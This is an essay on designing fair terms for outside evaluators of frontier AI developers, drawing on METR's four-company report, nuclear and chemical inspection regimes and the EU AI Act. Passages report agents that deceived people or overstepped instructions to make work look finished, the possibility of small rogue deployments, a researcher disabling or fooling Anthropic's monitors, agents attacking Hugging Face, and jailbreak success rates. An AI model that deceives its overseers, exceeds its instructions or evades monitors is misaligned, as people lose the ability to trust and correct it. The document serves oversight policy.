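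Under the clause, A and C claim B's power to approve the report, and A and B claim C's shorter visit and approved list. All three agreements end up worse than any of the originals, because each now combines the weakest parts of all of them. B's original deal was tolerable partly because the evaluator could spend 16 weeks talking to anyone, and C's because the evaluator could at least publish what it found.

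An evaluator that foresees this might refuse to make the first concession. Suppose it values a full agreement at 10 points, an agreement that gives the developer approval over the report at 4, and no agreement at 0. If three developers accept full terms and a fourth insists on approval, the evaluator will turn the fourth away, because three full agreements are worth 30 points and four weak ones are worth 16. If only one developer accepts full terms and three insist on approval, refusing the three leaves the evaluator with 10 points and giving way gets it 16. The clause therefore does the most damage when few developers accept full terms, because the evaluator then gives way and the developers that had accepted full terms can claim approval too.

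A floor prevents this by ruling out certain concessions. In the table, the floor leaves publication to the evaluator, lets it interview anyone and guarantees a visit of at least 12 weeks. C can still bargain its visit down to 12 weeks, and A and B can then claim the same, but none of them can claim the power to approve publication, because the evaluator cannot grant it. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a negotiator who cannot give way often gets a better deal than one who can.

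Some developers may choose to have no evaluator rather than accept the floor. In the example with three reluctant developers, the evaluator would have 10 points if none of them accepted the floor, 20 if one did and 30 if two did, so one acceptance would be enough to beat the 16 points from weak agreements. The floor also has to bind several evaluators, or a reluctant developer will go to one that has no floor.

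A clause could instead give every evaluator the best terms that a developer had granted to any of them. If OpenAI gave Apollo broader staff interviews, then METR and Transluce could claim the same. Good terms would spread, but OpenAI might offer fewer improvements because it would have to extend each one to every evaluator. The clause would suit basic rights, such as taking a dispute to the board, better than access that is burdensome to provide and that only one project needs.

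### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early test of whether one evaluator could treat several developers alike. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published one report on all four.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

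The evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

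METR says the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. A contract covering one model at one company could not have supported a statement about four of the leading developers, which is a strong argument for common assessments.

Anthropic gave METR a closer view of its safeguards than the other companies did. It was the only company where METR tested agent monitoring, over three weeks in March. A METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. At the other companies, METR had to rely more on what it was told about the monitoring.

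That difference penalised the company that gave the most access. METR could publish specific weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic had let someone look for them. Any similar weaknesses at Google, Meta or OpenAI stayed hidden, except for some that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI in the summer. METR also drew on incidents that the companies had reported to it privately, so a company that reported more of them gave METR more evidence against itself.

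METR's summary describes the four companies' monitoring as of "variable quality" without saying whose was better, and it gives its main conclusions for the group as a whole. Companies are probably more willing to join a report that doesn't rank them, but this also lets a company with poor monitoring share the credit for its rivals' better work. A future edition could list what each company showed METR and which requests it refused, without ranking their safety. A company that refused an inside test would then have to explain why, since Anthropic allowed one.

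### When different terms are fair

The argument against identical terms is that developers carry different risks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to dangerous capability thresholds, where the company deploys it, the company's in-house expertise and the risks of concern. The forum represents developers, but most of this is sensible. Suppose one company runs thousands of agents internally, and another makes a small model and runs none. Evaluators sent to read the second company's monitoring logs would have nothing to read, and fewer evaluators would be available for the first company.

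In-house expertise is the weak item on the forum's list. A company with a large safety team may need fewer outsiders to run its tests, but that doesn't mean it needs less checking. OpenAI, for example, had plenty of experts when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The scope, depth, length and team size of an evaluation should depend on the risk. But regardless of the risk, every evaluator needs the freedom to publish unfavourable findings, a route to the board and protection from retaliation, whether the visit lasts two weeks or a year. By this standard, most of the differences among OpenAI's four agreements are defensible. For example, METR and Transluce need different data because METR is studying a training run and Transluce is studying the quality of OpenAI's tests. The ban on Transluce publishing anything about internal-only models is harder to defend, since Apollo plans a public report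 that covers OpenAI's internal use of its models. If OpenAI can protect its secrets by redacting particular passages of Apollo's report, it could presumably do the same with Transluce's.

Duties can also rise with capability. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels work this way, since only the most advanced developers would aim above the lowest level for now. This spares smaller developers the most expensive reviews without exempting them from review. Choosing the threshold is difficult. The Illinois law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded laboratory with a very powerful model but few customers would be exempt from its audits. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover that laboratory, but someone would have to test the model to find out which duties applied, and a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to make its model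 look less capable.

Shared services would make that testing cheaper. METR has released Hawk, its platform for large-scale evaluations, as free open-source software, and at least one government unit uses it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme of standardised, independent evaluations using test data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A small developer could use services like these without negotiating for an evaluator's time.

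Tests of models don't cover how a company supervises its agents, and a small company can supervise its agents as badly as a large one. A pooled fund could pay a travelling team to spend two weeks a year at each small developer, so one team could cover 25 companies in 50 weeks. Two weeks is too short to find everything, but it would be long enough to check whether a company keeps records of what its agents do and whether anyone reads them. The fund could then pay for a longer visit to any company that failed this check. Because the team would visit 25 competitors, it would need strict rules about what information it carries from one to the next.

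## Applying the same terms to developers in different countries

An observation team that visits competing developers has to keep each one's secrets from the others. If the developers are in different countries, their governments care about those secrets too, and some governments would rather have no inspection than one by foreigners. This problem has hardly arisen yet because nearly all embedded observation in 2026 has been in American offices.

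### Who accepts observation now

Infosecurity Magazine lists six signatories to the White House accord, all American. The four companies in METR's spring report were also American. No developer outside the United States appears to have announced an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 had a wider membership. The sixteen companies named in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, two developers from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China. The text gives a special role to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies should consider evaluations by that government, or by bodies it thinks appropriate, as well as by independent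 third parties. They should also consult it, as appropriate, when deciding which risks are intolerable, and share information that is too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as the home government.

Companies might not have signed without these clauses, since few would promise to show their secrets to any government that asked. But the clauses let Zhipu keep its promise by informing only the Chinese government, and Anthropic by informing only the US government. Neither government learns how the other's companies are doing, and the public gets only what the companies publish about themselves.

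Most outside scrutiny of Chinese developers is compulsory and comes from the state, which Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* describes as a fundamental difference from the American approach. For example, companies must complete a security assessment before they offer certain AI services to the Chinese public. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The rules do not require frontier developers to assess a model's dangerous capabilities or publish the results.

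SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. Judging the companies by this share is a little unfair, because the 857 can't all be frontier models and the companies may have tested others in private. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

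*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a benchmark in July for risks such as data leaks and false answers. On 4 November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others signed a "self-discipline convention" on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include stronger security and better internal oversight but no outside evaluators. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, led the 20 founding organisations. If Chinese companies begin to admit outside evaluators, CAICT is a likely candidate.

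China also has a body that deals with foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the association is not part of their main group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

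The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first shared guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. But the network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers only tests that software can grade, and mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. The network plans to work on agents next. Even countries that trust one another have therefore not yet agreed on how to examine the behaviour that caused the summer's incidents or how to examine a company.

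China has started its own group. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). If both groups write testing standards, a developer could meet one group's standards without getting any recognition for it from the other.

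### Testing a model without its maker

American officials already examine Chinese models, and they don't need an invitation from the developers to do so. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. Evaluation is easiest when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run it.

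In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly, then ran nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

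The gap between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 depended on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. V4's training data may have included material like the public questions, or CAISI's private tests may happen to suit American models. The outside test was useful either way, because readers of DeepSeek's report alone would have seen only the more favorable comparison.

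The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. It notes that CAISI showed the gap between the US and China widening, while an index by the private firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly steady. CAISI's precautions make it unlikely that the scores are wrong. The choice of benchmarks could more easily introduce bias, and a Chinese or Singaporean institute could check for this by running its own benchmarks.

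CAISI's language has not helped its reputation for neutrality. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the first DeepSeek report, in 2025, an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. That finding matters to users in any country, but a Chinese developer reading Lutnick's statement would see little reason to help CAISI with the next test.

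CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, a week after its release and before its weights were due to come out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. They had tested the American models with safeguards switched off, but they tested Kimi K3 with its safeguards in place. This difference probably mattered less than it might have, because the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks.

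In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes had good reason to call their findings preliminary, but they were able to publish them before the weights became available to everyone.

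Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, also tested American models without being invited, in a 2025 study that checked them and Chinese models for dangerous capabilities. According to Mint, Moonshot began its own review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

A developer tested in this way gets worse terms than one that agrees to observation. It has no right to correct errors or redact secrets, and it cannot influence when the findings appear. But the examination is much shallower, because an uninvited tester sees only the model and cannot see how the company supervises its own agents.

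### Why a developer might refuse a foreign observer

The most obvious fear is that the observer works for a rival state, willingly or not, and neither side can remove this fear by choosing honest people. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, so even an honest Chinese evaluator might have to hand over what they saw. American evaluators have no equivalent general duty, but a Chinese developer would notice that the NSA takes part in the US government's testing programme and that CAISI's job includes assessing "adversary" AI.

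Security clearances could also cut foreign evaluators off from the most important findings. If a team finds that a model can hack into power stations, the government may classify the details. Clearances normally go to a country's own citizens, and only close allies share much classified material, so a foreign member of the team could lose access partway through the evaluation, even to a finding they had made themselves.

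Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in San Francisco counts as exporting it to that person's country. Monitoring logs are probably not controlled, but some chip designs are, and other technology may be added. A company's lawyers would want to check every system before a foreign evaluator got a login, so the evaluator could not have anything like an employee's access.

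Chinese law also creates obstacles. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers "work secrets", a loose category of sensitive official information that is not formally secret. An employee who told a foreign evaluator about a failure in a system sold to the government could be taking a personal risk, and might not know until afterwards. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

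That law matters because an American court can order someone to produce documents stored abroad. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that a French law forbidding such disclosure did not stop an American court from ordering it. If METR assessed a developer in Paris and kept its notes in California, a plaintiff in California could ask for them, and the developer might break French law by cooperating. Keeping the notes in France would help only if METR could not retrieve them on its own.

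None of these obstacles is absolute. For more than a decade, Chinese secrecy rules kept America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from inspecting the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law under which those companies could be removed from American stock exchanges. Two years later the two governments signed an agreement, and more than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit files. The board chose the files itself and saw them without redactions. China agreed because many of its companies wanted American investors. No similar benefit is yet available for letting in an AI evaluator.

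### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has different inspection rules for different states. States without nuclear weapons must put all their peaceful nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty recognises five states as having weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They have no such duty, but each has voluntarily listed civilian facilities that the agency may inspect. The agency inspects only a few of these facilities because its budget is limited and it has little to learn from checking for secret weapons programmes in states already known to have weapons.

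The voluntary offers to accept nuclear inspections began as an answer to a complaint about fairness. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while their American competitors went uninspected. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to the same inspections, except those with direct significance for national security. The offer revealed little about the American arsenal, but it showed that the United States would accept for its own industry the inspections it wanted for others. American AI developers that already admit evaluators could make a similar offer by admitting one from an allied or neutral country.

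When a state refuses an IAEA inspector, the standard agreement requires the agency to propose someone else. If refusals repeatedly obstruct inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its board. In 2023, these rules did not prevent Iran from withdrawing its approval from about a third of the most experienced inspectors working there. The agency objected strongly, but Iran had the right to do this. An AI agreement should allow each developer or government a small number of refusals, perhaps two for each visit, and then require it to accept one of the remaining candidates.

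The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a more useful model for protecting secrets. It lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and its rules on "managed access" let the host hide what has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern some other way.

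AI developers could copy nearly all of this. A developer could hide its architecture and training methods, then let inspectors pick 20 monitoring alerts at random from the last six months and trace who responded to each one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses a much stricter treaty that would ban some AI research, but one of its proposals would also suit voluntary observation. An AI system would read a company's code and report only whether the code breaks the agreed rules, so no foreign inspector would see it. Scher points out that inspectors would need to confirm that the right check ran every time and that nobody had manipulated the system.

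Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to a short-notice chemical inspection. American law also bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. A right that governments are too cautious to use does not reassure anyone, so an AI agreement should rely on routine visits, which imply no accusation.

### Four ways to make terms equal

| Design | Who observes | What is the same everywhere | Where it breaks down |
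|---|---|---|---|
| One international body | Staff of an agency that many countries own | Inspectors, rules and reports | Governments have to create it and then let its staff in |
| National evaluators with mutual recognition | Approved evaluators in the developer's own country | The protocol and the form of the results | One lenient country can devalue everyone's results |
| Mixed teams | People from several countries working together | What the team examines, if secrecy laws allow | Some members may not see what others see |
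| Market rules, such as the EU's | Evaluators hired by the developer, and experts sent by the regulator | The duties of everyone who sells in that market | Models that never reach the market |

An international body would treat developers most equally. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that grows out of the institutes' network. It would start with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards and check that countries apply them, and later try out inspections of data centres. To encourage countries to join, Belfield suggests letting only those with a certified regulatory system import the most advanced chips. The agency's work looks manageable because he expects rules on frontier AI to concern only five to ten companies.

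The plan's reliance on chips is also its political weakness. The United States and its allies control most of the supply, so China would probably see the agency as an extension of the export controls it already faces. The United States is no more enthusiastic. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

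Mutual recognition requires less of governments. Evaluators in each country follow a common protocol, and each country accepts the others' results. About thirty countries, not including China, already do this for the security of computer products under an arrangement called Common Criteria, in which licensed laboratories test products against a shared standard. These countries mostly recognise one another's certificates only for the less demanding levels of testing, and still largely rely on their own deeper tests, which matter for defence.

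AI evaluation might well develop the same way, with countries sharing results from tests of finished models but making their own arrangements for evaluators inside companies. That would still be useful, but it would be weakest where embedded evaluators could contribute most. It would also give each country a reason to approve lenient evaluators for its own companies, unless other members could check their work.

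Mixed teams include observers from rival countries, so no country has to rely on a rival's word. Aviation offers a precedent, because international rules give the country that built a crashed airliner the right to take part in the investigation. After a Boeing plane flown by China Eastern crashed in China in 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators and advisers from Boeing went there. But the country where the crash happened runs the investigation, and in 2025 China's aviation authority declined to release findings, saying they could endanger national security. Countries joining mixed teams for AI would therefore need an agreement on publication as well as the right to take part. Mixed teams make the most sense after an incident with victims in another country, because that country then has an obvious claim to send someone.

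### What the EU's market rules can and cannot reach

Of existing rules, the EU's AI Act comes closest to applying equal terms to developers in different countries. It covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, except for some open-source models that do not pose serious risks. The European Commission can send independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code.

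The Act also partly addresses the worry about secrets. It requires everyone who helps apply it, including outside experts, to keep business information and trade secrets confidential, explicitly including source code. Because this duty is set by law, a developer does not have to negotiate it, and it does not lapse when a contract ends. It will not satisfy a developer that mainly fears EU governments will read its files for their own purposes, and it does not prevent hacking.

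The Commission's first list of signatories to the Act's Code of Practice, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe, and Cohere from Canada. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was on the list. The code does not require outside evaluators to be European, so an American organisation could assess Mistral under the same rules as a French one assessing OpenAI.

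Because the Act regulates the European market, it has less force outside it. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful how far it covers the internal models involved in the summer's incidents. A company that sells little in Europe can leave that market. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights for free may have no office or revenue in Europe for the Commission to act against, while Europeans keep downloading the model.

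Companies that don't want to accept inspection can join an OECD reporting scheme based on a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, including whether they use outside experts, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first twenty or so reports appeared in April 2025 from organisations including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Companies from any country can take part on identical terms, but nobody checks the answers, so readers can compare only how companies describe themselves.

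### Three developers under identical and equivalent terms

Identical terms can produce unequal results. In a hypothetical case, an American, a French and a Chinese developer receive the same standard contract, which gives six people from an American non-profit employee-like access for four months. The six keep their notes in California and may warn the US government in an emergency. They publish a report from which the developer can cut secrets on narrow grounds.

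The American company signs, since Anthropic has already accepted most of these terms. The French company likes the publication rule but won't keep its records where American courts can reach them or let emergencies be reported to the US government first. The Chinese company rejects the whole contract, and its government might have forbidden it to sign anyway. Every developer got the same offer, but an outsider can observe only one company, or compare two if the French company's objections are met.

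Equivalent terms would fix the purpose of each clause and let the details vary. In their guidance on testing models, the network's members similarly want every model's answers scored the same way, but accept that the wording of questions may have to change so that each model performs as well as it can. For embedded assessments, the questions, publication rules and scoring would be identical. The evaluators' nationality, where the notes are kept and which authority is warned first would depend on the country.

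| Developer | What it would gain | What it would probably still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| American | A comparison with foreign rivals, and an answer to the charge that only Americans judge Americans | A Chinese observer near its training methods |
| French | Notes protected by French law, and one assessment that customers abroad and the EU might both accept | Sharing its unredacted report with a foreign government |
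| Chinese | A way to answer CAISI's reports with evidence from inside the company | Foreigners with company logins, and any publication that its government considers a state secret |

The evaluators at each company could stage 200 incidents, drawn at random from a shared collection, in which a test agent does something forbidden. They would count how many the company's staff noticed and dealt with within a day, so that outsiders could compare companies. If one company's real rate is 90% and another's is 80%, a comparison using 200 incidents at each would detect the difference about four times in five. With 50 at each, the comparison would usually miss it.

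The numbers are of little use if one country's evaluators inflate theirs. To check them, visitors from another country could repeat 20 of the staged incidents under managed access. If the evaluators reported a 90% success rate and the true rate was 60%, the visitors would see 18 or more successes only about once in 280 tries, so they would almost certainly detect the false report. If the true rate was 80%, they would see 18 or more about one time in five, so they could miss a modest exaggeration. The company might also put extra staff on alerts during the visit, so the visitors should take some of their cases from old logs.

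The American and Chinese governments would probably each object to visitors from the other country. People from a third country that both tolerate, such as Singapore, could make the visits instead. Tests of the model itself could run in a secure enclave, without a visit.

An outsider could then compare how quickly the three companies respond to misbehaving agents, what each refused to show and how much each removed from its report, but not how freely employees spoke. An engineer in Beijing who talks to evaluators from a ministry institute has good reason to be careful, and no protocol would correct for that. If the evaluators at the Chinese company reported no complaints from staff, readers should give that less weight than the same finding at a company where staff can talk without fear. After the dismissals at OpenAI, readers can't assume that staff in California can do so either.

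### Reasons to treat rivals differently

When two rival developers open up on equal terms, the leader gives away more than it receives because it has more secrets worth stealing. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports the accusation and quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who calls the American lead "narrow and fragile". An official who believes that the theft is happening and that the lead is fragile has a reasonable case for keeping any Chinese observer out of Anthropic, however well the contract protects its secrets.

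Another reason for different terms is that developers release models in different ways. An open-weight developer such as Moonshot has no weights to protect after release, so it has less to fear from foreign testers than OpenAI does. It also can't recall the model if testers find something dangerous, and users can strip out the safeguards. Treating developers equally according to risk would therefore mean lighter requirements for Moonshot on some points and stricter ones on others, above all an independent test before it publishes the weights.

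Chinese leaders reject the security argument in general terms. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not place one country's security above that of others, according to Ma and Zhang (2026), *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, in the state-run Global Times. China has strict secrecy laws of its own, so this is partly a complaint about chip controls. But the objection is still a serious one, because if security can justify any exception, a government can use it to protect its companies from embarrassment, and observers can't tell when it is doing so.

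The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century with openly unequal rules, which suggests that states will accept inequality if they get something in return. States without nuclear weapons received help with nuclear power and a promise that the others would work towards disarmament. Some states thought they were giving up too much, and India never joined, calling the treaty discriminatory. An AI arrangement with harsher inspection terms for China's developers than for America's would need to offer China something comparable, such as chips or recognition of its evaluators.

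Keeping rivals away from model weights, training methods and classified findings seems defensible, but it seems hard to defend different standards for reporting an agent that has attacked someone in another country. The US and China have begun with incident reporting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on the channel in September. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

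A channel between governments can carry only what each government knows. OpenAI was still notifying organisations affected by its agents in October, so if one of the targets had been Chinese, Washington might have had little to tell Beijing in July. Each government would need someone inside its own country's companies who could inform it of an incident within hours.
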